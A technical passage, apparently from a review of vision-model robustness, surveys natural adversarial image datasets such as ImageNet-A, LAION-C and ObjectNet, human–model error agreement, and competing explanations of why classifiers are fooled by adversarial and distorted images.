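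Two versions of ResNet-50 each classified ten crops of every downloaded photograph. The researchers discarded the photograph if either network got any crop right or gave the correct class a probability above 15 per cent. They also limited each confusion, such as Persian cat with lynx, to 15 appearances on the shortlist, so that a few common mistakes would not fill the collection. Finally, graduate students who had memorised the classes looked through the shortlist and kept clear pictures that showed only one class.

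For dragonflies, the researchers started with 81,413 photographs. The filter left 8,925, the limit on repeated confusions reduced these to 1,452, and the students chose 80, though they could have chosen hundreds more. About one photograph in a thousand reached the final collection. This fraction is not an estimate of how often a classifier fails on dragonflies, because the procedure discarded all the successes and many of the failures.

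Ordinary classifiers score 90 per cent or more on the usual ImageNet pictures of the 200 classes in ImageNet-A. On ImageNet-A itself, the network DenseNet-121 scored about 2 per cent and the much deeper ResNet-152 scored 6.1 per cent, compared with 0.5 per cent for random guessing. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that their graduate students got about 90 per cent right.

The wrong answers are often nothing like the object. Li, Li and colleagues (2021) describe several in *Rethinking Natural Adversarial Examples for Classification Models*. The network ResNeXt-50 labelled a stingray "volcano" with a probability of 87.8 per cent, and gave "stingray" 3 per cent. It labelled a lynx on a wooden bridge "park bench" with a probability of 72.8 per cent, and gave "lynx" less than 0.1 per cent. Hendrycks and colleagues describe other photographs in which classifiers mistook a swimming alligator for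 a cliff, a lynx and a fox squirrel.

The human figure of 90 per cent is rough, because it comes from students who knew the list of classes well and an average doesn't show how many people would agree on each picture. Some of the 7,500 photographs are probably ambiguous. But even if only half are unambiguous, a model that gets 2 per cent of the collection right is right on 150 photographs, so its answers would differ from people's on at least 3,600 unambiguous ones. The universal claim of output alignment, that a model gives people's answer on every unambiguous input, is therefore false for such a model even on unaltered photographs.

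### Objects that are not on the list

Hendrycks and colleagues also built ImageNet-O, a set of 2,000 pictures of things that belong to none of the thousand ImageNet classes. They started with a version of ImageNet that has many more classes and removed the thousand standard ones. From the remaining pictures, they kept those that a ResNet-50 assigned to a standard class with high confidence, then selected clear ones by hand. ImageNet has a class for triceratops, for example, but none for *Tyrannosaurus rex*, which appears in ImageNet-O. Other pictures show verdigris, the green coating that forms on copper.

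A classifier with a fixed list of answers cannot label these pictures correctly, but it could give low probabilities to all its classes. To test this, the researchers mixed the 2,000 pictures with ordinary photographs from 200 familiar classes and ranked them from the model's least confident answer to its most confident. A good model would rank the unfamiliar objects first. The score is the area under the precision–recall curve, which is 100 per cent for a perfect ranking and about 16.7 per cent for a random one, because one picture in six is unfamiliar.

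On this set, the classifiers' confidence was almost useless for telling unfamiliar objects from familiar ones. ResNet-50 scored 16.2 per cent, ResNet-152 scored 18.0, and DeiT-base, which has a quite different design, scored 24.8. Like the fooling images described earlier, these pictures are relevant to output alignment only if "none of these" is an allowed answer.

### What selection does to the scores

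ImageNet-A's creators removed every photograph that the original ResNet-50 got right, so that model was bound to score near zero on the collection. When Li, Li and colleagues tested a ResNet-50 on it, the model scored 0.00 per cent.

The informative results on ImageNet-A come from models that were not used to select its photographs. Suppose networks A and B each classify 90 per cent of ordinary photographs correctly, and a researcher keeps only those that A gets wrong. B would still score 90 per cent on them if its errors were unrelated to A's, but zero if both networks erred on exactly the same photographs. The ImageNet-A results are much closer to the second case. Hendrycks and colleagues trained a new ResNet-50 from scratch, with the same design as the network used for selection, and it scored only 2.17 per cent. DeiT-base scored 28.2 per cent, still far below its accuracy on ordinary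 photographs.

The networks make some of the same errors on ImageNet-A as each other, where people answer correctly. The students' 90 per cent accuracy makes it unlikely that most of these photographs are simply too dark or cluttered for anyone to recognise.

Lau, Kim and colleagues (2021) applied the same idea to object detectors, which draw and label a box around each object in a picture. For *Natural Adversarial Objects*, they collected 7,934 images on which a detector called EfficientDet-D7 made confident mistakes, and had five annotators check each one to confirm that the object was obvious. The detector labelled a shark "airplane" and a coin "clock". Its mean average precision, a score that depends on both finding and naming objects, fell from 53.4 on a standard test set to 13.6 on the new one, a drop of 74.5 per cent. The score of an older detector, Faster R-CNN, fell by only 36.3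 per cent.

The researchers chose the images to defeat EfficientDet-D7, but this selection does not explain the whole difference, because most of the collapse also occurred in other detectors, as it did with ImageNet-A. RetinaNet, which played no part in the selection, dropped from 39.2 to 11.1, or 72 per cent. Faster R-CNN dropped less, from 21.2 to 13.5, because it started lower, and it finished level with EfficientDet-D7.

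The name "natural adversarial example" can mislead in two ways. The pictures come from searching enormous numbers of photographs for the worst cases, although "natural" suggests a fair sample of the photographs cameras take. A photograph is also adversarial only for particular models, while the name suggests a property of the picture itself. A photograph that every network misclassified in 2019 may be easy for a later one. The search resembles an attack in that someone looks for inputs on which the model errs, but the searcher picks from existing photographs and cannot adjust them.

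### Small objects in crowded or unlikely places

Li, Li and colleagues noticed that objects in ImageNet-A tend to be smaller than those in ordinary ImageNet pictures and to have more cluttered backgrounds. Many also appear in unusual surroundings. For example, stingrays in ImageNet are mostly in water, while some in ImageNet-A are on the shore or in the air.

Researchers took 100 random photographs from ImageNet-A and used a technique that highlights the areas of a picture that contributed most to a network's answer. The network, ResNeXt-50, got only 6 right. In about 70 per cent of the pictures it got wrong, the highlighted areas did not overlap the object at all.

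To test whether the background was causing errors, the researchers built classifiers into object detectors. A detector proposes regions of the picture that might contain an object and classifies each region separately, which removes much of the background. The researchers took the label with the highest confidence as the answer for the whole picture. The table gives accuracy on ImageNet-A in per cent.

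| Network | Classifying the whole picture | Classifying proposed regions |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 3.9 | 10.2 |
| ResNeXt-101 | 7.4 | 22.3 |
| EfficientNet-B7 | 38.1 | 45.7 |
| EfficientNet-B7 trained with AdvProp | 44.7 | 54.0 |

The two smaller networks had extra training on pictures with boxes drawn around the objects, which may explain some of their gain. EfficientNet-B7 gives a cleaner comparison because the researchers did not retrain it. They gave it 20 candidate regions that another network had proposed, and its accuracy still rose by nearly 8 percentage points. This is good evidence that surroundings cause some of the errors.

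Cluttered backgrounds don't cause all of the errors. Even the best score in the table is far below the students' 90 per cent, and the regions that a network proposes may miss the object. Li, Li and colleagues therefore cropped the objects by hand, which removed the clutter and the need to find the object. Classifiers still did much worse than skilled human annotators on the cropped pictures. Lau and colleagues found that their detector relied on what was inside the box and made little use of the background when assigning a label. The two findings are compatible, because a detector is trained to locate objects, while a plain classifier learns only one label for the whole picture.

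### New photographs that nobody chose to defeat a model

A less biased way to test a classifier is to collect new photographs without using a network to choose them. ImageNetV2 is the mildest test of this kind. Its makers followed ImageNet's original procedure as closely as they could, so its photographs, ten for each class, are much like those in ImageNet. Models still do somewhat worse on it than on the original.

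It is hard to say how much worse classifiers do on ImageNetV2, because the result depends on how obvious the chosen pictures are. Hendrycks and colleagues report that ImageNetV2 matched the difficulty of the original ImageNet only when its makers used the pictures that online workers found easiest. They also cite a later estimate that the true drop in accuracy is below 3.6 per cent, compared with drops of more than 50 per cent on ImageNet-A. ImageNetV2 is therefore weak evidence that classifiers disagree with people. It mainly shows that an accuracy score depends on the source of the images, and that even a careful copy of that source can give a different score.

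ObjectNet involves a larger and more deliberate shift. As Li, Li and colleagues explain, its makers recruited people online to take new photographs with controlled backgrounds, object rotations and viewpoints. A chair might lie on its side in a bathroom, with the camera pointing down at it. People rarely take such photographs for their own purposes, but a person with time to look would normally still recognize the chair.

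This design has an advantage over ImageNet-A because no network influenced the choice of pictures. The selection therefore didn't put particular classifiers at a disadvantage or guarantee low scores. The makers also set the pose and background deliberately, so a researcher can compare pictures that differ mainly in one of them. But accuracy alone doesn't show how classifiers compare with people. Some objects are hard for anyone to recognise from behind or below, and researchers need human answers to the same photographs to tell which pictures are hard for people too and which are hard only for the model.

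### Effective robustness

Models that do better on the original ImageNet test generally do better on shifted pictures too. A rising score on ImageNet-A or ObjectNet may therefore reflect general progress, with no special gain on unusual pictures. Researchers use effective robustness to separate the two. It is the accuracy a model has on the new test set beyond what its score on the original test set predicts:

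effective robustness = a_new − β(a_old),

where a_old and a_new are the model's accuracies on the two sets. The function β is a curve fitted to the scores of many ordinary models, and it gives the new accuracy to expect from a given old one.

Suppose the curve predicts 50 per cent on the new set for models that score 75 per cent on the old one, and 58 per cent for models that score 85. A model that improves from 75 to 85 on the old set and from 50 to 58 on the new one has zero effective robustness both before and after. A model that scores 75 on the old set and 60 on the new one has an effective robustness of 10 points. Zero effective robustness means that a model copes with the shift about as well as others with similar scores on the old set, not that it copes badly.

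CLIP, a model from 2021, has a positive value. It learned from captioned pictures on the web, and it classifies a picture by comparing it with the written name of each class. *What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the ViT-B/16 version scores 66.7 per cent on ImageNet, 60.9 on ImageNetV2 and 47.9 on ImageNet-A. The EfficientNet-B7 in the table above scores 84.4 per cent on the ordinary pictures in ImageNet, almost 18 points more than CLIP, but only 38.1 on the unusual ones in ImageNet-A, almost 10 points less.

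CLIP's lead on ImageNet-A may overstate its advantage for two reasons. First, the test images were chosen because a network trained on ImageNet misclassified them, which puts other networks with the same training at a disadvantage, but not CLIP. Second, a model trained on web data may have already seen the test images or very similar ones. Li, Li and colleagues raise this concern about any large dataset collected from the internet, since ImageNet-A's images also came from there.

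Even so, scores on ImageNet-A have risen. Most networks in 2019 scored below 10 per cent, while CLIP gets nearly half the photographs right without any training on ImageNet's labels. Huang and colleagues also tested more than 20 methods that adjust CLIP or its answers while it is in use, again without labels, and the best reached 58.4 per cent. These CLIP figures are for a fairly small model that is now five years old, so newer models may score higher.

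CLIP's performance also varies between test sets, so a single figure for robustness would not show where it does well or badly. The same version scored 74.0 per cent on a set of paintings, sculptures and other renditions of ImageNet objects, 46.1 per cent on sketches and only 25.5 per cent on ImageNet-C, which adds noise, blur, weather effects and digital faults to ordinary photographs.

### Distortions that are new to web-trained models

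Because blur and noise are no longer new to web-trained models, Li, Klein and colleagues built LAION-C from six artificial distortions that rarely occur on the web. They applied each at five strengths to 4,368 photographs from 16 everyday categories. They then measured the distance between this set of images and LAION, a huge web collection. The distance from LAION was about 70 for LAION-C and about 40 for ImageNet-C.

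Nineteen students classified the distorted pictures in a darkened laboratory. After each picture disappeared, they had two seconds to click one of 16 icons. Each student judged 600 pictures, 300 with each of two distortions, for a total of 11,400 answers. The students practised on other distortions so that they would not get used to the ones in the test. The researchers also ran 58 vision models on the full set, and GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro on part of it.

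The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over the five strengths. The best model is not the same one in every row.

| Distortion | What happens to the picture | Average person | Best person | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | Small photographs of similar colour replace its tiles | 50.8 | 58.0 | 53.6 |
| Vertical lines | Short, coloured line segments replace the image | 43.6 | 55.3 | 58.2 |
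| Glitched | Blocks slide sideways and colours separate | 71.0 | 78.7 | 78.2 |
| Luminance checkerboard | Squares become lighter or darker in a grid | 53.1 | 63.4 | 98.6 |
| Geometric shapes | Circles, stars and other shapes cover it | 34.3 | 40.4 | 81.0 |
| Stickers | Patches from other photographs cover it | 29.1 | 35.7 | 53.4 |

The best model, a version of EVA, averaged 67.5 per cent across the six distortions, compared with 55.2 for the best human observers and 47.0 for the average person. GPT-4o scored 54.1 and Gemini 1.5 Pro 50.2. One ResNet-50 scored only 19.9 per cent, so not every classifier beats people on these pictures, and those that do are recent.

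People still score higher than the models on mosaics, but that lead may be due to sampling error. Only about six people saw each distortion, and a score based on 300 answers has a margin of error of nearly 6 points either way. The models' lead on the checkerboard, shapes and stickers is far too large for sampling error to explain.

Many of these pictures have little to do with the universal claim, though. At the greatest strength, stickers cover about 92 per cent of the object and shapes about 93 per cent. The recorded label comes from the original photograph, but people who see what remains have no shared answer for a model to match or contradict. Getting such a picture right therefore raises a model's accuracy but doesn't show that it agrees with people. Li, Klein and colleagues think some models do this by using scraps of background still visible between the stickers.

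They also measured error consistency, κ, which compares how often two observers get the same images wrong with how often that would happen by chance. Their plot shows values of about 0.15 to 0.45 between models and people, although their main text gives the range as 0 to 0.4. They note that older models had similar values in earlier work. This suggests that models have become much more accurate on distorted pictures but still don't fail on the same ones as people.

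These values are difficult to interpret. Each student saw different pictures, so there is no κ between two people to compare them with. Li, Klein and colleagues also compared each model with a single set of human answers to both easy and nearly impossible pictures, and mixing the two can itself raise κ. Suppose that half the pictures are easy and half are hard, and that a person and a model each get 90 per cent of the easy ones and 10 per cent of the hard ones right, with unrelated errors within each half. They are then both right or both wrong on 82 per cent of the pictures. Since each is right half the time overall, chance agreement is only 50 per cent, and κ comes out at 0.64 solely because both make more errors on strongly distorted pictures.

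### Comparing models at a difficulty that people set

Xu, Dickens and colleagues avoid this problem by calculating agreement separately for each distortion at each strength. They also put all the distortions on one scale, using the effect on human accuracy described earlier. For an accuracy a, let l = ln(a / (1 − a)). The score for a set of distorted pictures is

Δ = (l̄_d − l̄_u) / s_u,

where l̄_d is the average of l over the people who saw the distorted pictures, l̄_u is the average for undistorted pictures, and s_u is the standard deviation for undistorted pictures. In their data, l̄_u is 2.14, which corresponds to an accuracy of about 89 per cent, and s_u is 0.28. If everyone got 80 per cent of a distorted set right, l̄_d would be 1.39 and Δ about −2.7. If everyone got half of them right, Δ would be about −7.6.

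This scale gives the strength settings of different distortions a common unit, which they otherwise lack. For instance, a certain amount of blur is about as hard for people as a certain filter that removes everything except fine detail, though the two pictures look nothing alike. The four groups of distortions mentioned earlier are ranges on this scale. Xu and colleagues call them reference, near, far and extreme, and left the extreme range out when comparing models.

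The researchers compared the answers of 31 models with existing human answers to distorted pictures from 16 categories. There were 14 types of distortion, and four people had answered for each type and strength. The models came from three families. Convolutional networks, such as ResNet, build up their answer from small neighbouring areas of the picture. Vision transformers can relate distant parts of the picture from the start. Vision–language models, such as CLIP, learn from pictures and text together. For each model, the researchers averaged κ and misclassification agreement, which measures how often two observers choose the same wrong label when both are wrong. They divided this by the same average for pairs of people, so a model that agreed with people as well as people agree with each other would score 1.

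Which model family agreed most with people depended on how hard the pictures were. On moderately hard pictures (the near range), vision–language models and convolutional networks agreed with people more than vision transformers did, although the transformers were typically more accurate on undistorted pictures. In the far range, convolutional networks fell behind both other families, and under heavy blur or noise their κ with people was close to zero. A study that used only one level of difficulty could therefore have found either convolutional networks or transformers more humanlike, depending on the level.

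Xu and colleagues say they cannot tell whether architecture or training accounts for the differences between model families, since the vision–language models were also trained on different data. The rankings also rest on one chosen strength per distortion in each range and on answers from only four people.

People's agreement with one another also changed with difficulty. In the near range, they tended to fail on the same pictures and often chose the same wrong label, as if the distorted picture suggested a particular false answer. In the far range, their errors varied more from person to person. Low contrast was an exception, because people still agreed closely on which pictures they could not recognise but not on what to call them.

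No model in either range came near the level of agreement between people. On moderately hard pictures, several models approached it in misclassification agreement alone, meaning that when a model and a person both failed, they often made the same mistake. Models and people differed more, and more consistently, in which pictures they failed on, as measured by κ.

Part of that difference may arise because unequal accuracies limit how high κ can go. Scaling difficulty by human accuracy makes the task equally hard for people across distortions, but it doesn't make people and models equally accurate. A model that is more accurate than people under some distortion can fall short of the human level of κ for that reason alone.

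This limit disappears when accuracies match, but a person and a model with the same accuracy can still make different errors. On the glitched pictures in LAION-C, the best person scored 78.7 per cent and the best model 78.2. If κ between them were 0.45, the top of the range that Li, Klein and colleagues plotted, one would be right and the other wrong on about 19 per cent of the pictures. With the same accuracies but a κ of 0.15, that share would be about 29 per cent.

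## What causes the disagreement?

A network and a person can be equally accurate on distorted pictures and still fail on different ones, so they probably rely on different evidence. Ordinary training does nothing to prevent this, because it raises the probability of the recorded label however the network arrives at it. Some explanations of the disagreement therefore start from the patterns in the training data. Others start from the geometry of images with thousands of values, or from how networks pack information into their layers.

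### Predictive patterns that people do not use

Attacks may work because networks learn faint patterns that people never notice but that reliably predict a picture's label. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) propose this explanation in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. Training for accuracy favours any pattern that predicts the label, whether or not people can see it. An attacker can then make the faint patterns indicate a different label without changing anything that people see.

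Their definitions are for two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1. A feature is any function f that turns an image into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1 over the data. It is useful if

E[y · f(x)] > 0,

which means that it tends to be positive for one class and negative for the other. It is robustly useful if this average stays positive even when an attacker makes the worst change δ within the budget to every image:

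E[min_δ y · f(x + δ)] > 0.

A non-robust feature is useful but not robustly useful.

An invented example shows how a feature can be both very useful and very fragile. It uses a fixed pattern of plus and minus signs, one for each of the 3,072 values in a small colour image. Images of one class are brighter by 0.01 wherever the pattern has a plus and darker by 0.01 wherever it has a minus. Images of the other class have the reverse. Each value also varies at random with a standard deviation of 0.2, so nobody would see a shift of 0.01, which is less than three of the 255 brightness steps.

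Adding up all the values with the signs of the pattern gives a score that averages +30.7 for one class and −30.7 for the other, with a standard deviation of 11.1. The sign of the score gives the right class 99.7 per cent of the time, and E[y · f(x)] is 0.94. But an attacker with a budget of 8/255 can move the score by 96.4, enough to bring the average down to −2.0. (Neighbouring pixels in real photographs are far from independent, so real figures would differ.)

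To find out whether real networks use such features, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set in which almost nothing else could help a network learn to classify normal images. They picked a new class for each CIFAR-10 training image, used an adversarial attack to alter the image until an ordinary network gave it that class, and labelled the altered image with the new class. The whole set looks mislabelled to a person, who might see a dog labelled "ship". They then trained a new network on this set in the ordinary way and tested it on normal images with correct labels.

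They picked the new classes at random in one version and by a fixed rule in the other. For example, the rule might give every dog image the class "ship". A network that learned only from what people see in the fixed-rule set would then call every dog in the normal test a ship, and would score zero. The table gives the actual accuracy on normal test images, in per cent.

| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted version of ImageNet |
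|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3 | 96.6 |
| Altered images, random new labels | 63.3 | 87.9 |
| Altered images, labels changed by a fixed rule | 43.7 | 64.4 |

The new networks scored above the 10 per cent that guessing would achieve on CIFAR-10, so they had learned something about real ships from pictures of other things. They must have learned it from alterations that people can hardly see.

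If this account is right, attacks should transfer between networks, because networks trained on similar photographs should learn similar patterns. Ilyas and colleagues trained five kinds of network on the fixed-rule set. The kinds that scored higher on normal images had presumably learned more of the original network's features, and attacks on that network fooled them more often.

In a complementary experiment, they started with an adversarially trained network, which had learned from attacked images, and synthesised a training set containing mainly the features that this network used. Ordinary training on the new set produced a network with some robustness. The training data alone can therefore make a network more robust, though here a specially trained network had shaped the data.

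The alterations in the mislabelled sets may carry traces of the new class that people could in principle see. Ilyas and colleagues cite Gabriel Goh, who found that such traces account for a small amount of accuracy in the random version. The traces are unlikely to explain the fixed-rule result, because the much stronger visible content in that version always points to the wrong class.

A more serious objection is that some attacks don't use predictive patterns at all. Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples that don't transfer to other networks, and a new network can't learn to classify normal images from them. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) uses the name "adversarial bugs" for attacks that exploit blind spots in one set of weights. Ilyas and colleagues accept that attacks can have other causes. They reply that networks will remain vulnerable as long as they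 use predictive but fragile features.

Critics also dispute what the patterns are. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) sets a stricter test. If non-robust features are as useful as ordinary ones, a network should be able to learn good general-purpose representations from them alone. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) suggests that many of the patterns are small parts of things people recognise, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. In that case, people and networks would use some of the same evidence but give it different weight. The mislabelled sets cannot settle this, because a network could learn from these sets in either case, whether the patterns were faint whiskers or meant nothing to anyone.

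### Texture and background

Faint patterns explain why tiny deliberate changes fool networks, but they don't obviously explain why a network labelled a lynx on a wooden bridge "park bench". The corresponding explanation for ordinary photographs is that networks rely on cues that people can easily see but give less weight.

Robert Geirhos and colleagues reported in 2019 that networks trained on ImageNet are biased towards texture. One of their pictures has the outline of a cat and the skin of an elephant. People tend to answer "cat", while the networks tend to answer "elephant". Elephant skin and elephant outlines nearly always appear together in photographs, so a network can reach high accuracy in training by using either. A network can also use backgrounds, such as water to recognise a stingray if nearly every stingray in the training set is in water.

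On this view, accuracy should fall when a photograph separates an object from its usual texture or surroundings, and should recover when someone removes the misleading part. The ImageNet-A results described earlier only partly support this. Classifying smaller regions of each photograph helped, but networks still did much worse than people on objects cropped by hand.

The two kinds of picture also differ as evidence about output alignment. A picture of a cat with elephant skin may be ambiguous, because a person could defend either answer. It shows which cue a network follows when two cues conflict. A picture of a stingray on a beach has only one right answer, so a network that gets it wrong disagrees with people.

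Replacing elephant skin in an image means changing colour values by far more than 8/255, so the skin is not a non-robust feature as defined above. Networks use both faint patterns and texture because training favours whatever predicts the label, but stopping a network from using faint patterns would not stop it from using texture.

### Errors in noise imply errors nearby

Random noise also makes networks misclassify some images. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* that this weakness and adversarial examples have the same source. If a network gets even a few noisy versions of a picture wrong, it should also misclassify other images very close to the original.

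The argument is easiest to follow for a linear model, where a flat boundary separates correct answers from errors. Suppose the noise has standard deviation σ at each of n values. The total length of the noise, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared changes, is then about σ√n. Only the part that points straight at the boundary can carry the image across it, and that part has standard deviation σ however large n is. If a share μ of the noisy images are errors, the distance from the original to the boundary is

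d = −σ Φ⁻¹(μ),

where Φ⁻¹(μ) is the value that a standard normal variable falls below with probability μ.

With σ = 0.1 and an error rate of 1 per cent, Φ⁻¹(0.01) is −2.33 and the nearest error is 0.23 away. The noise itself has a typical length of 5.54 in a CIFAR-10 image, more than 20 times that distance. A change of length 0.23, spread evenly over the image's 3,072 values, alters each by about one brightness step. In three dimensions, the noise would have a typical length of only 0.17, less than the distance to the nearest error.

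Ford and colleagues tested the formula on deep networks. For each image, they found the noise level at which the network made 1 per cent errors, then used an attack to look for the nearest error. On most images, the noise level and the distance to the nearest error were related much as in a linear model. For one ImageNet photograph, of a panda, the network classified 0.1 per cent of noisy versions as "miniature poodle". The formula predicts that the nearest poodle error is at a distance of 0.246 from the photograph, and the attack found one at 0.189. The noise had a typical length of 31.4.

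These results show that no strange boundary is needed to explain why adversarial examples are so close to the original images. They don't explain why a network makes errors in noise. The link between errors in noise and the distance to the nearest error is also only approximate. Training on noisy images mainly increased the amount of noise the networks could tolerate, while adversarial training mainly increased the distance to the nearest error. The adversarially trained network departed furthest from the linear prediction, with errors farther away than expected.

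A related result applies to every classifier, linear or not. The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality implies that, for a given error rate μ, noisy images are farthest from errors when the boundary of the error region is flat. At least half of all noisy versions of a picture must therefore lie within −σΦ⁻¹(μ) of an error. This bound does not cover the distance from the original picture to an error.

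The limit grows very slowly as errors become rarer. At σ = 0.1, cutting the error rate from one in a hundred to one in a billion raises the limit only from 0.23 to 0.60. Changing every value of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 moves the image a distance of 1.74. The error rate would have to be below about one in 10⁶⁷ for half the noisy images to be farther than that from any error. Ford and colleagues conclude that robustness of this kind requires almost no errors in noise.

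Some researchers have used similar theorems to argue that adversarial examples are inevitable in high dimensions. But the theorems derive their conclusions from a given error rate, so they don't rule out adversarial examples being absent in a classifier that makes no errors. They also require an exact description of how images are distributed, which nobody has for photographs, so the proofs mostly concern artificial distributions, such as points on spheres. Ford and colleagues add that even if strict limits exist for real images, current classifiers may be far from reaching them.

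Human vision is another reason for doubt. The inequality isn't specific to networks, so it applies to people as well. If people misnamed 1 per cent of the noisy versions of some photograph at σ = 0.1, a change averaging about one brightness step per value would be enough to turn half of all the noisy versions into pictures that people misname. People don't seem to be nearly that fragile. Their error rate on clear pictures with mild noise is probably far too low for any experiment to measure, and the theorems don't rule out a network with an equally low rate.

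### Ignoring changes that people notice

A classifier can also fail by keeping its old label when someone changes a picture enough that people would label it differently. Jörn-Henrik Jacobsen and colleagues drew attention to this failure in 2018 and called it excessive invariance.

Every classifier must ignore many of the ways an image can change. A linear model that computes ten logits from 3,072 pixel values has at least 3,062 independent directions in which the image can change without altering any logit. Ignoring a change is harmless if people ignore it too, as they mostly do with faint static, but it causes disagreement if people rely on it to classify the image. Suppose a network separates ships from cats by detecting water. If someone replaces the ship in a photo with a cat on a raft, people will change their answer to "cat", but the network will still answer "ship" because the water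 is still there.

Researchers can look for such failures by searching for two images that a network represents almost identically and asking people whether they look alike. *Do Invariances in Deep Neural Networks Align with Human Perception?* (2021) reports that the result can depend heavily on how the images are generated, and that different loss functions in the search led to very different conclusions. Even if one search produces pairs that look alike to people, the network may still ignore differences that people notice.

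The usual defence against attacks is to keep a network's answer stable when no pixel changes by more than a budget ε, but this can cause excessive invariance. Suppose x shows a clear 3, and someone can turn it into a clear 8 within that budget. A network that labels x correctly and is stable around it must also label the 8 as a 3. Robust accuracy would count that answer as correct, because it is defined on the assumption that no change within the budget alters what people see.

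If two images with different right answers differ by at most 2ε at every pixel, the image halfway between them is within ε of both, so no classifier can be both correct and stable on the pair. Larger budgets make such pairs more common. At ε = 0.5, a network that is stable around every image must give them all the same answer, because pixel values lie between 0 and 1 and a change of at most 0.5 per pixel can turn any image into the same uniform grey.

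In 2020, Florian Tramèr and colleagues altered pictures such as handwritten digits slightly, in ways that changed what people saw in them. Networks with defences against ordinary attacks kept their old answers. Some of these networks came with a proof that small changes would not affect their answers, which guaranteed that they would get the altered pictures wrong.

Stability is not bad in general. At 8/255, few changes to a clear photograph would make people give it a different name, so the conflict is mainly a problem for larger budgets and simple images. But the distance to the nearest picture that people would label differently varies from image to image, so a single ε can be too large for one image and too small for another.

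### The region a model assigns to a class

A network that ignores many large changes will give the same label to a vast range of images. Salvatore and colleagues argue that the size of this range is the main cause of adversarial examples. They define a network's perceptual manifold for a class c as the set of all images to which it gives that class with high confidence:

PM(c) = {x : p(c | x) > 0.9},

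where every pixel value of x lies between 0 and 1. If the manifold for "cat" spreads through nearly all of image space, any photograph of a dog is close to something the network confidently calls a cat.

Nobody can list the manifold, so they sampled it. They started from uniform random static and repeatedly changed the pixels to raise p(c | x) until it passed 0.9. For each class they collected many such images and measured how many dimensions the collection spreads over, using the participation ratio:

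(Σ_j λ_j)² / Σ_j λ_j².

Here λ_j is the variance of the images along direction j, with the directions chosen to be uncorrelated. If the images vary equally in two directions and not at all in the rest, the ratio is 2. If the two variances are 9 and 1, it is 100/82, or about 1.2. The table compares the sampled manifolds with photographs of the same kinds of thing.

| Model | Values per image | Participation ratio, model | Participation ratio, photographs |
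|---|---|---|---|
| Standard network, CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | about 3,060 | about 10 |
| Most robust networks, CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | about 250 | about 10 |
| CLIP, small images ("a photo of a cat") | 3,072 | 2,650 | 10 |
| Standard ResNet-50, ImageNet | 150,528 | over 130,000 | about 20 |
| CLIP, full-size images | 150,528 | over 135,000 | about 20 |

A second method estimates dimension by comparing each image's distances to its two nearest neighbours. On CIFAR-10, it gives about 20 dimensions for the photographs and at least 500 for the standard network's manifold. For CLIP, Salvatore and colleagues set a minimum similarity between image and text instead of a probability. A string of random letters then gave a manifold of about the same dimension as a meaningful description did.

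They predicted that more robust networks would have smaller manifolds, and found a clear negative correlation between robustness and manifold size across 18 CIFAR-10 networks. Pictures from a network with a robust accuracy of 43 per cent looked like static. A network with a robust accuracy of 71 per cent produced a recognisable horse, dog or deer for a few classes, and these classes had some of the lowest participation ratios, between 80 and 140.

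#### How dimension relates to distance

A simplified model shows why dimension should matter. Let D be the number of values in an image, and let the manifold be a filled ellipsoid with d dimensions and a random centre. For a random image, the expected squared distance to the ellipsoid is roughly

(D − d)/6 + max(0, √(d/6) − R)²,

where R is the root mean square of the ellipsoid's radii. The first term covers the D − d directions in which the ellipsoid has no width, because two random values between 0 and 1 differ by 1/6 on average after squaring. The second covers the other d directions. There the image is about √(d/6) from the centre, and R of that distance lies inside the ellipsoid.

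With D = 3,072, a 20-dimensional ellipsoid gives a squared distance of about 509. For a full-dimensional ellipsoid, Salvatore and colleagues report about 50 in a simulation with radii spread evenly between 6 and 30. Those radii make R about 19.3, so the printed formula gives (22.6 − 19.3)², or about 11. This result is too low because the formula treats the ellipsoid as a sphere. Calculating the nearest point on the ellipsoid gives about 52, close to the simulated value.

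Even a squared distance of 50 is far too large to explain the usual attacks, because changing every value by 8/255 gives a squared length of only about 3. The simplified model also predicts little benefit from going below 250 dimensions, where the squared distance is already about 470. If this held for attacks, the most robust networks would have almost no room to improve. Yet the one with a robust accuracy of 71 per cent still fails on about 29 per cent of test images under attack. The average distance from a random image to a region of high confidence is a poor guide to the distance from a particular photograph to its nearest error.

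#### Does the comparison hold up?

The human side of the comparison contains only natural photographs, so the number 10 doesn't cover everything people would call a cat. People would also recognise cats in many other pictures, such as drawings and photographs with static added. Allowing for static alone wouldn't close the gap by this measure, though. Adding independent noise with as much total variance as the photographs themselves would raise a participation ratio of 10 to only about 40.

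The two sets also come from different procedures. Pure static has the maximum participation ratio, 3,072, because all its values vary equally and independently. If a network classifies static as a cat after a tiny change, the sampled images remain almost pure static, and their measured dimension will be close to that maximum. The sampling method therefore produces at least part of the correlation between short distance and high dimension, which Salvatore and colleagues treat as a second confirmed prediction.

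The confidence threshold could also account for some of the difference in dimension. Standard networks often assign test photographs a probability of at least 95 per cent, while the robust networks assign 60 to 70 per cent to those they classify correctly. A threshold of 90 per cent therefore includes many real photographs for standard networks, but for robust networks it excludes typical photographs and requires unusually high confidence.

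The evidence from real networks is also correlational, because none of the 18 had been trained specifically to have a small manifold. Adversarial training could separately make networks more robust and make it harder to alter static until they confidently classify it as a cat.

Two of the same researchers had earlier found the opposite relationship with a different kind of robustness. In *What does a deep neural network confidently perceive?*, Fort, Cubuk and colleagues (2022) took random flat slices through image space and searched each one for an image that the network confidently assigned to a chosen class. If slices with only a few dimensions usually contain such an image, the class region must have nearly as many dimensions as the whole space. For a well-trained CIFAR-10 network, every class region had more than 3,000 dimensions. Across many networks, those with higher-dimensional regions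 were more robust to random noise and 15 common types of distortion. Networks that were wider or trained on more data also tended to have higher-dimensional regions.

The two findings could both be true. Fort and colleagues didn't test attacks. Their measure also depends on how easily a slice meets the region, while the participation ratio depends on how a sample of images varies. But together the findings rule out the idea that a smaller region makes a network agree better with people on every kind of image.

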